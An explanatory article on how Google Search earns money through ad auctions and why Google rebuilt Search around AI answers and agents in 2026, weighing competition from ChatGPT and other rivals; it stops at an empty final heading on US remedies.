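# Why Google rebuilt Search around AI answers in 2026

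## How Google Search earned money before AI answers

Google Search is a general search engine, which is software that responds to a user's question with links to web pages and other information. Larry Page and Sergey Brin left Stanford University to found Google in 1998, and it is now the largest business of its parent company, Alphabet. Searching costs the user nothing because advertisers pay for it. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 lists $224.5 billion in revenue under "Search and other", the line that includes search advertising, out of a total of $402.8 billion. In May 2026 Google rebuilt its search box around answers written by artificial intelligence (AI), which changed the product that brings in more than half of Alphabet's revenue. Under the older arrangement, Google copied web pages, sent users to them through links, and charged advertisers for some of the clicks.

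### From web page to results page

Google does most of the work of Search before anyone submits a query (a single search or question). A program called a crawler starts from a list of known websites, downloads their pages, follows the links to other pages, and repeats the process. Because pages change, the crawler keeps revisiting them, and it returns to a busy newspaper more often than to a site few people read. Google analyses the text and images on these pages and stores the results in a very large database called an index. A page missing from the index cannot appear in search results, however good it is.

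Google's software corrects a query's spelling, adds synonyms and then narrows the index in stages. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), Judge Amit Mehta's ruling that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, gives rough sizes for each stage. The index covers hundreds of billions of information sources out of trillions. Retrieval cuts those to tens of thousands, ranking systems score several hundred closely, and the top ten or so reach the user. The scores depend partly on what earlier users did. One ranking system, Navboost, uses 13 months of records of which results people clicked, and Google's rival Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data. Google handled nearly 90% of US queries in 2020, helped by payments to browser developers, phone makers and mobile carriers, mostly to be the default search engine on their products. Those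 payments totaled more than $26 billion in 2021.

Google tells site owners that it does not accept payment to rank a page higher among these links or to crawl it more often. Advertisements appear in separate, labelled slots, which Google fills by auction.

### The auction for clicks

Text ads and shopping ads are the two main kinds of advertisement on Google Search. Text ads look much like ordinary results but are labeled "Sponsored", and Google's policy at the time of the trial allowed at most four on a page. Shopping ads show a photograph and a price. Text ads brought in about 80% of Google's search advertising revenue in 2020. Advertisers pay for both kinds only when a user clicks on the ad. Each such click is called a paid click, and the average amount advertisers pay Google for one is the cost per click.

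Google runs billions of these auctions a day, each in the moment between the query and the results page. For a text ad, the advertiser has chosen keywords in advance and named the most it will pay for a click. The highest bid does not automatically win. In the simplified formula that the court took from Google's records, each ad receives a score:

score = bid × predicted click rate − β

The predicted click rate is the estimated chance that this user will click this ad. The last term, β, is a deduction for "blindness", meant to account for the ad's effect on how users engage with ads in future. Multiplying the bid by the predicted click rate makes sense for a seller paid by the click, since even a high bid earns nothing if nobody clicks the ad.

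The winner then pays only what it needs to stay ahead of the runner-up. In an example with invented numbers and β set to zero, shoe shop A bids $2.00 and has a predicted click rate of 10%, for a score of 0.20. Shoe shop B bids $3.00 and has a predicted click rate of 5%, for a score of 0.15. Shop A wins despite its lower bid. It needs a bid of only $1.50 to match B's score, so it pays $1.50 plus a cent if the user clicks.

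An ad must also reach a minimum score to appear, and that minimum can determine its price. *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, a Google help page for advertisers, gives an example with five competitors whose scores are 80, 50, 30, 10 and 5, and a minimum score of 40 for the slots above the results. The first advertiser pays enough to beat the second's score of 50. The second has no eligible rival below it, so it pays enough to clear the minimum of 40. The third and fourth appear below the results, where the minimum is 8, and the fifth does not appear.

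Google sets the floor, and it has adjusted other parts of the auction too. One change, called "squashing", artificially raises the runner-up's predicted click rate. If Google lifts shop B's rate from 5% to 6%, B's score becomes 0.18 and shop A's price rises from $1.50 to $1.80, although neither shop has changed its bid. Google executive Jerry Dischler testified that squashing prevents runaway winners and gives smaller advertisers a chance. It does have those effects, but company records described several of the auction changes as ways to raise revenue. In 2019 Google began occasionally swapping the top two entrants' scores at random, so a leader had to bid far more to be sure of the slot. Earlier tests had suggested that this would raise the price of a click in the top slot by about 5% to 6%. Other experiments indicated that Google would keep roughly half the added revenue from such increases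 after advertisers reacted. The court concluded that Google had used monopoly power to charge more for text ads than it could have in a competitive market. PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling* reported that a later ruling in the case requires the company to disclose changes to the auction.

So Google partly decides how much a click costs, though its staff wrote of a price "ceiling" above which advertisers might leave.

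### Revenue per query

Search revenue breaks down into four terms:

revenue = queries × share of queries showing ads × paid clicks per ad-bearing query × cost per click

This equation is true by definition, and it helps show which factor changed. In a hypothetical example, users submit 1,000 queries, and ads appear on 20% of them, or 200. Users click an ad on 10% of those 200, which makes 20 paid clicks. At $1.50 a click, Google earns $30. Revenue per query, meaning search advertising revenue divided by the number of queries, is 3 cents.

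The real figure seems to be roughly that size. Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising and commerce products, said Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year (Srinivasan, 2025, *AI, personalization and the future of shopping*). Google's "Search and other" revenue for 2024 was $198.1 billion, or just under 4 cents a search. This is better read as an upper limit, because the search count is a minimum and the revenue also includes ads on Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play store.

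Alphabet publishes yearly changes in paid clicks, which are the product of the first three terms of the identity, and in cost per click. In 2025 paid clicks rose 6% and cost per click rose 7%, which together imply growth of about 13%, in line with the actual growth in Search and other revenue. An outsider cannot tell from the paid-click figure whether people searched more, saw ads more often or clicked on them more readily, and those are the terms that AI answers are most likely to affect.

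The 3-cent average also obscures how much earnings vary between queries. In the invented example, 800 queries show no ads, another 180 show ads that nobody clicks, and the remaining 20 bring in all $30. The court found that about 80% of actual Google queries are noncommercial, meaning that Google does not try to earn money from them with search ads. The other 20% count as commercial because some advertiser will pay to appear beside them.

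Advertisers will pay for searches that suggest someone is about to spend money. A person who types "tennis racquet" probably wants to buy one now, and the search is a far stronger sign of that than an article the same person read yesterday. Advertisers have no sale to make to someone looking up the boiling point of ethanol. If one click in fifty leads to a sale and a sale yields $100 of profit, each click is worth up to $2 to the shop, and competition pushes its bid towards that figure. Bids also differ widely among commercial queries, because a customer for a mortgage or a long holiday can yield much more than a customer for socks. Online travel companies were among Google's largest advertisers at the time of the trial.

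The number of queries is therefore a poor guide to income. Adding 500 noncommercial queries to the example would leave revenue at $30 but lower revenue per query from 3 cents to 2 cents. Removing 20 typical queries with ads, 2% of the original total, would reduce revenue by 10%.

### Pages in exchange for visits

Google ranks pages written by others and mostly does not pay for them. Websites let its crawler copy their pages in return for referral traffic, the visits that come from links on another service. Sites that sell goods, subscriptions or advertising space can earn money from these visits. A site owner can block the crawler with a small file of instructions, but risks losing the visits.

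Search companies don't sign contracts with the owners of ordinary web pages, but they do sign them for some specialised data, such as travel listings. Some of these agreements explicitly trade data for traffic. The court described one such agreement, in which the data provider decided that Bing was sending it too few visitors and asked for money as well. Bing refused, and the partnership ended.

Google had been answering some questions on its own page for years before generative AI, which composes text or images. Platformer's *Google's broken link to the web*, written in May 2024, gave the Super Bowl's starting time as a typical example of the information Google used to take from websites. A website loses one brief visit when Google shows a one-line fact, but a composed answer can cover the material of several articles.

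### The first AI answers, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Google responded in February 2023 with a public pilot of its own chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft announced a version of Bing that used OpenAI's technology. That May, Google opened an experiment called the Search Generative Experience to users who opted in, and in March 2024 it began testing AI summaries on some users who had not opted in, according to Search Engine Land's *Google rolls out AI Overviews in US with more countries coming soon*.

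Google made the AI-written summaries a standard feature in the United States on May 14, 2024, under the name AI Overviews. They appear above the links on an ordinary results page, but not for every query.

AI Mode, Google's conversational search, goes further by replacing most of the list of links with an AI answer and letting the user ask follow-up questions. It splits a question into subtopics and runs many searches at once, a technique Google calls "query fan-out". (Those searches don't count as queries in the identity, since no user submits them.) Google's *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* introduced the feature on March 5, 2025, as an experiment for paying subscribers. Everyone in the United States gained access from May 20, and Britain followed in July. By Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) in October, AI Mode worked in 40 languages and had more than 75 million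 daily users.

### What an AI answer can change

Any of the four terms can change. The best evidence from these years concerns the first. Elizabeth Reid, the head of Search, reported in *AI in Search* (2025) that AI Overviews had raised use of Google by more than 10% in large markets such as the United States and India, for the types of query that show them. The figure came from an experiment that compared people who saw the summaries with people who did not, which is sounder than comparing one year with the next, but it measured queries rather than revenue. Google hoped for incremental queries, which users would not have made on Google without the AI feature.

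Whether additional queries increase revenue depends on the other terms. Suppose all queries in the invented example rise by 10%, to 1,100, while the share of ad-bearing queries that get a paid click falls from 10% to 9%. Revenue falls slightly, from $30 to $29.70. If the extra 100 queries are all noncommercial and show no ads, revenue falls to $27.

Users might click less because a summary at the top of the page has already answered their question. At the 2024 launch, Reid (2024) promised in *Generative AI in Search* that ads would keep their own slots on the page, but users may not click on them. AI Mode removes most of the page that held those slots. The share of queries showing ads could still rise, since a long question, such as a request for a vacuum cleaner suited to a small apartment with pets, tells an advertiser more than two keywords do. Srinivasan said that commercial queries had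 increased with AI Overviews but gave no number. Cost per click might also rise if people who read an answer before clicking buy more often.

Websites let Google copy their pages in exchange for visits. Google needs those copies for AI answers as much as for a list of links, but readers of an AI answer may never open the pages. Reid wrote in 2024 that a link inside an AI Overview drew more clicks than the same page would have drawn as an ordinary listing. That comparison leaves out pages with no link in the summary and readers who stop at the summary. Search Engine Roundtable reported that sites could not opt out of just AI Overviews when the feature launched.

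Google and the websites also lose out on different queries. When a summary answers a factual question, the site that supplied the fact may lose a visit, but Google loses no search advertising because that query showed no ads. Google still has some stake in traffic to other websites because it sells advertising on other companies' sites and apps. That business brought in $29.8 billion in 2025, about an eighth of Google's "Search and other" revenue.

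## The May 2026 redesign and the reasons Google gave

Google announced the redesign on May 19, 2026, at I/O, its annual conference for software developers in Mountain View, California. Fortune (2026) reported that the keynote speeches lasted about two hours and dealt almost entirely with AI. Google called the new search box the biggest upgrade to the box in over 25 years. It looks much like the old one, and most of the change comes after the user types something. The user can now follow up on a question in a conversation, or turn it into a standing request that Google works on for weeks.

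### What Google announced

The search box grows as the user types. Google's *A new era for AI Search*, the company's main account of the changes, says the box accepts images, files, videos and open Chrome tabs as well as text. Google's AI also suggests fuller ways to word a question, whereas the older autocomplete mostly guessed the end of a phrase. In an example from AARP's *What I Learned at Google's Big Tech Conference*, a user might now ask for a nearby hiking day trip with great views, dog-friendly trails and a lunch spot with convenient parking. Someone using keywords would probably have needed several searches for that.

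An ordinary results page still comes first, often with an AI Overview at the top. Until May, users had to click a button to ask the AI a follow-up question. Now they can ask it directly, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained, and the exchange continues in AI Mode with the earlier question kept as context. Reid told reporters that Google wanted to remove the "friction" between AI Overviews and AI Mode so that most users "don't have to think about where to go", according to techyes' *Google search ai update io 2026* (2026). Users who want only the traditional results have to select a tab labeled "Web".

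Google did not make AI Mode the default, a change that some people who make their living from search rankings had feared. The first screen is still a results page, and only follow-up questions move to AI Mode. This matters a good deal for Google's income because the results page holds the established advertising slots. Marie Haynes, a search consultant quoted by PPC Land, nevertheless told her audience that Google was getting close to making AI Mode the default. When she asked follow-up questions, she ended up in AI Mode without needing to click on any website.

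The new Search runs on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which became the default model in AI Mode worldwide on the same day. In *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), Google advertised the model as fast and, on long tasks, often less than half the cost of other leading models. It also writes code, so Search might answer a question about how a watch works by building a small interactive simulation. For a task that lasts months, such as a fitness plan, Search can build what Google calls a mini app, a tracker that uses reviews, maps and local weather and that the user can return to each week.

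An information agent keeps searching for something the user has described once. It checks blogs, news sites, social posts and Google's own data on finance, shopping and sports, and sends a summary when something relevant changes. Google's main example was someone hunting for an apartment who lists every requirement and then hears only about listings that match. One user can run several agents at once.

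Google also expanded Search's help with bookings. A user might ask for a private karaoke room for six on a Friday night, with food served late. Search gathers prices and availability and links to the venue or booking service, where the user completes the booking. For home repair, beauty and pet care, Google can call businesses for the user.

Finally, Google expanded access to Personal Intelligence, an option that lets AI Mode use a person's Gmail and Google Photos. Bloomberg's *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email* (2026) gives the example of a traveler who turns it on and can get suggestions that consider hotel bookings in old emails.

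### Who got what, and when

PPC Land (2026) noted that most of these features needed no subscription. Subscribers to two of Google's paid AI plans, Pro and the more expensive Ultra, mainly got earlier access.

| Feature | Who could use it | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding search box | Everyone, wherever AI Mode is available | From May 19 |
| Follow-ups from an AI Overview into AI Mode | Everyone | May 19 |
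| Gemini 3.5 Flash in AI Mode | Everyone | May 19 |
| Personal Intelligence | Subscribers first, then everyone in nearly 200 countries and territories | January 22; free from May 19 |
| Information agents | Ultra, then Pro, then everyone | June 12 to September 28 |
| Generated visuals and simulations | Everyone | Promised for summer 2026 |
| Wider booking help and calls to businesses | Everyone in the United States | Promised for summer 2026 |
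| Mini apps | Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States first | Promised for "the coming months" |

For the last three rows, the dates are Google's promises from May rather than confirmed launches.

Information agents reached Ultra subscribers, who paid $99.99 or $199.99 a month, on June 12 (Li, 2026, *Google AI Mode starts rolling out Search agents*). A user started one by including a phrase such as "alert me when" in a question to AI Mode. On September 28, Google began opening the feature to all users worldwide, with alerts arriving through the Google app (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Rolls Out Monitoring Capabilities In AI Mode To All*). Making the feature free within four months suggests that Google cared more about getting people to use agents than about charging for them. The wider release also came sooner than some observers expected. I Love SEO, a search marketing site, had taken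 an interview with Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, to mean that agents would reach the general public in 2027.

Google kept changing the product through the fall. In October it added clearer links and more context about sources to its AI answers (Budaraju, 2026, *More ways to connect with the web from Search*). By mid-November AI Mode no longer displayed the name of the model it was using, and Pro subscribers could use Gemini 4 Carbon, a newer model previously limited to Ultra subscribers (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*). On November 19 Google added a collapsible sidebar to its desktop homepage for reopening recent AI searches. It did so despite complaints from users and its own employees (Dent, 2026, *Google's latest home page redesign makes Gemini even more prominent*).

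### One request under the old Search and the new

*Google is making its biggest change to the search bar in years* (Eadicicco, CNN) describes another of Google's examples, in which a user asks Google to tell them when any of their favorite athletes announces a sneaker collaboration or a signature shoe. This is a good test of how the redesign affects Google's business because advertisers pay for shopping requests.

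As a hypothetical example, suppose the user follows four athletes and searches for news of each once a week, opening one page each time. Over eight weeks, that makes 32 searches and 32 page visits. If two of the athletes announce a shoe during that period, a user with an information agent submits one query, receives two updates, and perhaps opens one link from each.

| Over eight weeks | Old Search | Information agent |
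|---|---|---|
| Queries the user submits | 32 | 1 |
| Web pages the user visits | 32 | 2 |
| Screens on which Google could show an ad | 32 | 3 |

The three screens in the last column are the first answer and the two updates, and they count only if Google chooses to put ads there. The agent runs many searches in the background. Nobody sees those results, so the searches use computing power without creating any place for an ad.

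Some screens are worth more to advertisers than others. In 30 of the 32 old searches, the user found no new shoe to buy. A retailer might still have sold that person a different pair, but the two searches that turned up a new release were probably the valuable ones, and the agent sends its updates at exactly those moments. How much Google loses depends on what the other 30 searches used to bring in. If every screen were worth the same, Google would need to earn almost eleven times as much from each of the three new ones to break even. If those 30 searches brought in very little, the agent costs Google almost nothing in advertising and saves the user a couple of months of checking.

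The comparison also overstates use of the old Search, since few people would really search 32 times. A more casual fan might search twice in eight weeks, or see the news first on social media and never come to Google at all. For that person, the agent adds opportunities to show an ad. The first request to the agent may be a query the person would not otherwise have made, and every alert brings them back into the Google app. When the feature opened to everyone, Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Search, said Search would also suggest things to monitor while people were searching. That should bring in users who would not have thought of asking.

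Websites lose more visits in the first case. A sneaker blog that could have had a visit every week gets one only when there is news, or none if the update already gives the shoe's name, price and release date. With the karaoke request, the user may skip the pages that list and compare venues but still has to visit the provider's site to book, so the provider keeps the visit that leads to a sale.

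### "Google less" and the reasons Google gave

Eadicicco opened with the line "Google wants to help you google less". She saw the redesign as perhaps Google's biggest shift yet away from traditional search, and as part of an effort to adapt a decades-old business to the age of AI. The sneaker example supports her view, since one request replaces a long series of searches.

Google said people were searching more. AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users, and total queries on Search had reached a record in the previous quarter. Google attributed this to people discovering how much more Search could do for them.

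Both descriptions can be true. A user may need fewer searches for each task and still bring Google many more tasks, including some that were too awkward to attempt with keywords. The record is limited evidence for this, because Google gave no figure for it in May and a growing service will set records whether or not it changes its homepage. Reid's 2025 experiment on AI Overviews was better evidence that AI answers lead people to search more, but it did not cover agents, which are designed to remove the need to search again.

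Google also emphasized longer questions. "Your curiosity doesn't always fit into keywords", it wrote in the announcement, and the expanding box gives people room to write out what they want. This is in some tension with getting people to ask more questions, because one long question often replaces several short ones. The hiking request is a single query, but it gives Google far more information than "hiking trails near me" would. Google presented a better understanding of what users want as a separate reason for the redesign. It described the box as "designed to anticipate your intent", and Personal Intelligence is meant to let the AI understand the user's circumstances as well as their words.

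Longer queries also help Google sell ads, since their details give more businesses a reason to bid and help Google predict which ad the user will click. Google said that understanding users' intent better was a reason for the redesign, but its main announcement of the Search changes did not mention advertising. Given how Google makes its money, it is fairly safe to infer that it also wanted better ads, but whether those ads would earn more is uncertain.

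Reid's explanation was mostly about convenience. She said the redesign brought "the best of web and the best of AI together", while critics objected that it would be harder to tell where information came from (Michigan Public, 2026). She went further in the keynote, saying that Google Search was now AI Search from end to end, according to AI Search Decoded's *Google I/O 2026 Debrief* (2026). Pichai talked less about Search than about a general move into an "agentic AI era", in which people hand tasks to software instead of working through them step by step. On the earnings call in October, he said agents would become "a unifying layer across our products", including Chrome, Android and Google's office software.

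The reasons Reid and Pichai gave, convenience and a new era, don't explain why Google acted in May 2026. Reporters mostly attributed the timing to competition, though Google's announcement named no rival. Eadicicco wrote that the changes brought Search closer to the products of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had taken over some of the work of search engines and browsers. TechSpot's *Google is remaking Search in ChatGPT's image* also cited pressure from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. Bloomberg had interpreted the January release of Personal Intelligence as an attempt to stay ahead of OpenAI and others.

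The competitive explanation fits what Google built. It also overlaps with Google's own explanation that users want to ask longer questions, because chatbots are a large part of why people now expect to write to a computer in full sentences. Eadicicco's more specific suggestion was that Google's new autonomous features looked like a direct response to OpenClaw, an AI agent that became popular early in 2026 for running programs without constant prompting. This is harder to judge, because Google had been working on agents for years before that.

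Those earlier agents had not caught on, largely because they were unreliable. Tulsee Doshi, a product manager at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, told CNN that the models were still in an "uncanny valley" where people could not fully trust them and so were unsure what to use them for. This may help explain why Google began with agents that only watch and report. A monitoring agent that makes a mistake sends a useless alert or fails to report a shoe the user wanted, while an agent with access to the user's credit card can buy the wrong pair.

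### The reported plan for 2027

In late November 2026, Business Insider reported on an internal document that Reid had shared with some employees in October. The document set out a plan to turn Search into a "personal knowledge agent" in 2027 and beyond. Schwartz (2026) noted in *Google Search To Become Personal Knowledge Agent* that Google declined to comment. In a separate email to staff, Reid described the goal as moving Search "from primarily finding to also doing".

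TechSpot's *Google's internal roadmap turns Search into a "personal knowledge agent"* (2026) gave the fullest summary of what the plan requires. Google would need models that reason and plan better, and material that has been hard to obtain, such as textbooks and expert medical content. It would also need to know a great deal about each user, including their interests, subscriptions, favorite sources, current projects and apps. The roadmap states, "We cannot build the most personal knowledge agent without knowing you extremely well."

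The sneaker request refers to "my favorite athletes" without naming any, so Google has to know who they are or ask. Under the 2027 plan, the user might not need to make the request at all. Search is supposed to keep people caught up "without you having to do any work at all", and Discover, Google's personalized feed of articles, would use AI to cover subjects that matter to a user "even if no one has written about the topic before". Advertisers bid to appear beside the results when a user submits a query. If nobody submits one, Google has to put ads somewhere else or charge for something else.

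Google had started on parts of this before the report appeared. It had recently released Tasks, a renamed version of the agent Spark, which can send emails, call businesses and make purchases. Users could also connect Google Wallet and Google Drive to AI Mode, giving it access to more of their personal information. McNeal (2026) mentioned in *Google wants to transform Search into a proactive 'personal knowledge agent'* that Google was preparing to let people opt out of having their searches used for AI training without losing their search history. McNeal also quoted Reid acknowledging to staff that Search was growing amid "shifting user sentiment" and users' "fatigue with low-quality content".

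## ChatGPT and other rivals for Google's searches

A chatbot can hurt Google by taking queries of any kind, by taking the commercial queries that advertisers pay for, or by becoming the first place people go for information. These losses would cost Google very different amounts. In the invented example of 1,000 queries, Google would lose about $15 of the $30 it earns if 100 queries with ads went elsewhere, but nothing if 100 queries without ads did.

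When people start their research in a chatbot, Google can lose the searches that earn it advertising money along with those that don't. Suppose someone renovating a kitchen asks ten questions over a month. The first eight are about things like how long grout takes to dry, and no advertiser bids on them. The last two are searches for a tile shop and a plumber. Google loses no advertising if the user takes only the first eight to ChatGPT. But by then the plans for the kitchen are all in one ChatGPT conversation, so it is easy to ask for the plumber there too.

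### How many queries ChatGPT takes

Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said at a dinner for journalists on November 2, 2026 that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached roughly a fifth of Google's volume. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, objected that Fry gave no Google figure, time period or region. It was also unclear what Fry was counting. Ehsan quoted him as including basically anything people would once have taken to a traditional search engine. The Verge, as relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), reported a narrower definition that counts a question only if it triggers a web search. That excludes requests for simple definitions and instructions, which people make often.

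Outside estimates are lower. Ehsan cited two companies that sell search-marketing tools. Ahrefs put ChatGPT at about 12% of Google's volume in February 2026, and seoClarity put it at 7.5%. Ahrefs also calculated a cruder ratio of 18% by dividing ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts in July 2025 by Google's roughly 13.7 billion daily searches. But many of those prompts were requests to fix code or write an email, so ChatGPT's search volume relative to Google's depends on how many of them resemble a search.

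Ahrefs's estimate that ChatGPT handles 12% of Google's search volume implies that about two-thirds of ChatGPT messages are searches. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025), a paper written partly by OpenAI staff, used software to sort a large sample of messages by purpose and found that about 24% were seeking information in mid-2025. Applied to the same totals, that share puts ChatGPT at about 4% of Google's volume. This is probably too low, because the paper counted requests for practical advice separately, and people used to google practical questions such as how to fix a dripping tap.

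These estimates also use old counts. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited 1.2 billion in September 2026. If each user asks as many questions as before, the 12% from mid-2025 would have become about 20%, though Google's own growth would lower that figure. Fry's figure is therefore believable if "search" is defined broadly, but under a strict definition ChatGPT is still much smaller.

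None of this shows how many queries Google lost. People ask ChatGPT some questions they would never have typed into a search engine, and they ask others on both services. Tracking the same people over time is a better test. In 2025 Semrush, another search-marketing company, compared how often a panel of web users used Google before and after they first tried ChatGPT. Their use of Google did not fall and may have risen slightly. The comparison covered people who took up ChatGPT in early 2025, when it was a weaker product, and it counted visits rather than the value of each query. Still, this result and Google's own report of growing query volume are evidence that people did not simply replace Google with ChatGPT.

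### The fall in Safari searches

On May 7, 2025, Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified that searches in Apple's browser, Safari, had fallen in April for the first time in 22 years, and he blamed AI. He was speaking at the hearing on what Google should have to do about its search monopoly. Google pays Apple a share of its advertising revenue, about $20 billion in 2022, to be Safari's default search engine. Cue expected Apple to add AI search services to Safari eventually, but he did not think they were ready to be the default.

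Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% that day, which took roughly $150 billion off the company's market value. Google replied within hours that overall queries were still growing, including "total queries coming from Apple's devices and platforms".

Both companies could have been right, because searches made on an iPhone in the Google app or Chrome do not count as Safari searches. Neither company published numbers, so outsiders could not measure the decline or tell how much of it came from people moving to another Google product. Cue's company also had a stake in his testimony. The Justice Department wanted to stop Google's payments to Apple, and a ban would look less necessary if chatbots were already taking Google's users. But Cue was under oath and talking about his own company's browser, so the decline was probably real.

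One month's decline in searches in one browser was weak evidence for a $150 billion fall in Alphabet's market value. Google's "Search and other" revenue grew 12% in the quarter in which Cue testified.

### The queries that pay

Chatterji and colleagues found that only about 2% of ChatGPT messages were about products to buy, or around 50 million a day at the July 2025 volume. If a fifth of Google's queries are commercial, as the US court found, Google handles about 2.7 billion of them a day, more than 50 times as many. This comparison overstates the gap, because a commercial query on Google might be about a hotel, a mortgage or a plumber, while the paper's category covered only products. Even so, ChatGPT's share of commercial queries was probably well below its share of all queries.

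OpenAI has since built an advertising business aimed at those queries. It began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and shows them to people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, according to 杨 (2026), in *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on August 31 that ads had reached a $1 billion annualized run rate, with tens of thousands of advertisers. A run rate scales revenue from a short recent period up to a full year, so about $19 million in one week gives a run rate of $1 billion.

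OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in early December that the annualized run rate for ChatGPT ads had risen from $2 billion before the holiday season to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautioned that one of the busiest shopping days of the year is a poor guide to ordinary weeks.

The $2 billion figure is therefore the better one to compare with Google's. Google's "Search and other" revenue was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $253 billion a year at that rate, so ChatGPT's ads were bringing in less than 1% as much. If ChatGPT really handles a fifth of Google's volume, OpenAI earns about 4% as much per search-like question as Google earns per query.

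That comparison measures OpenAI's sales, which are a poor guide to Google's losses. Google still loses a commercial query when someone asks ChatGPT for a tennis racquet and sees no ad. The low figure does show that advertisers have not yet moved much of their money to ChatGPT. Just before the August announcement, agencies complained on LinkedIn that they were not seeing results from ChatGPT ads, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). In October, OpenAI said it would add pictures of sponsored products to ads that had shown only a name, a logo and a link.

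### Where people start

The evidence that people turn to ChatGPT before Google is mostly about how habitually they use it. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI had reported 900 million users in February. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that the longer people have ChatGPT, the more often they use it and the wider the range of tasks they use it for. This is what one would expect if people were learning to go there first, though OpenAI can't see what the same people do on Google.

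In *Google’s Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* (Smith, 2026), Nick Fox, the Google executive who oversees search and advertising, said ChatGPT's early success surprised him because people embraced it even though it was slow and inaccurate. Google had spent two decades making search fast and reliable, and it had misjudged how much speed and reliability people would give up for a direct answer. Fox still did not think Google should have released its own chatbot sooner.

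The May redesign makes most sense as an answer to this problem, because sending follow-up questions straight into AI Mode gives users one less reason to leave Google. Nate Elliott, an analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026), said the way for Google to win in AI was to persuade users that they had no reason to leave for another service.

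Smaller rivals are a weaker threat so far. Fortune reported that Perplexity, an AI search start-up, was handling close to 1 billion queries a month when OpenAI claimed 780 million weekly users for ChatGPT. Google says it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or over 400 billion a month, so Perplexity's volume was about a quarter of one percent of Google's.

Anthropic matters more in the market for business AI subscriptions. The finance company Ramp analyzed contracts and payments from more than 50,000 American businesses. Eadicicco reported Ramp's finding that in April 2026 Anthropic had 34.4% of paid AI business subscriptions, OpenAI 32.3% and Google 4.5%. Google was therefore far behind in selling AI to companies as a separate product, but the figures don't cover search, which is free, or consumers.

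### Growth before the redesign

Alphabet's accounts showed no sign of the threat before May 2026. Search and other revenue grew 10% year on year in the first quarter of 2025, 12% in the second, about 15% in the third, 17% in the fourth and 19% in the first quarter of 2026, the fastest rate since early 2022. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled over the same period, from about 400 million to 900 million.

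Google could cite these figures as evidence that its early defense worked, because AI Overviews and AI Mode already let people get AI answers without going elsewhere. Reid's experiment partly supports this, because people who saw the summaries searched more. A skeptic could use the same figures to argue that the threat was exaggerated. If ChatGPT mostly answers questions that never earned Google money, or that nobody used to ask, Google's revenue would have grown even without AI Mode.

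Revenue growth doesn't show which explanation is right. About half of the growth in 2025 came from a higher cost per click, which can rise even while some users leave. Google could also lose many noncommercial queries before its revenue suffered. A proper test would withhold AI answers from some users for a year or two and count how many left for ChatGPT. If Google has run such a test, it hasn't published it.

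The skeptic has the better case on revenue up to early 2026. ChatGPT received few shopping questions and sold very little advertising, and the panel of new users kept going to Google. Growth slowed to 12% in the third quarter of 2026, but Google blamed part of that on lower earnings from AI Mode. The skeptic's case is much weaker on habits. Hundreds of millions of people had started taking their questions to another company within four years, and that would be hard to reverse by the time Google's accounts showed lost revenue. This gave Google a good reason to act early, even at some cost.

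### Google's advantages

Google started with much better distribution than any chatbot. It owns Chrome and Android, and it pays to be the default search engine in other companies' browsers and phones. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) noted in *OpenAI says it would be happy to scoop up Google's Chrome* that OpenAI's search product had struggled to reach people. OpenAI's head of ChatGPT testified in April 2025 that the company would be interested in buying Chrome if the court forced a sale.

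Distribution is also hard for regulators to undo, and people who switch browsers may keep using the same search engine. The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which restricts what very large platforms can do, had moved about six million people to the Firefox browser, yet Google kept around 90% of the search market, according to a July 2026 University of Antwerp analysis described by PPC Land.

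Google also has an advantage in data. Its ranking systems learn from far more clicks than any rival has recorded, and its crawler can reach more of the web. Many large sites allow only a few crawlers to save bandwidth, but almost none can do without Google's. The European Commission concluded that the data behind Search makes Google's chatbots better than ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude at finding material on the web.

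ChatGPT's growth suggests a limit to that advantage. Better data may help Google give better answers, but it did not stop people from trying ChatGPT. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI's search probably relies heavily on Microsoft's Bing, along with an index of its own. Microsoft's chief executive said in 2023 that Bing had about 3% of the search market, after more than a decade of effort. Much the same results became far more popular once ChatGPT turned them into answers.

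Finally, Google builds its own AI models, so it can put a new model into Search on the day it releases it, as it did in May, without buying one from a competitor. Dave McCarthy, an industry analyst who spoke to Eadicicco, could think of no other company with a huge consumer audience, a research laboratory and a cloud computing business. Google also has search profits to help pay for the computing, while OpenAI is still looking for ways to cover the cost of its free users. Alphabet expected to spend $180 billion to $190 billion on AI infrastructure and chips in 2026.

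### The US remedies and the appeal

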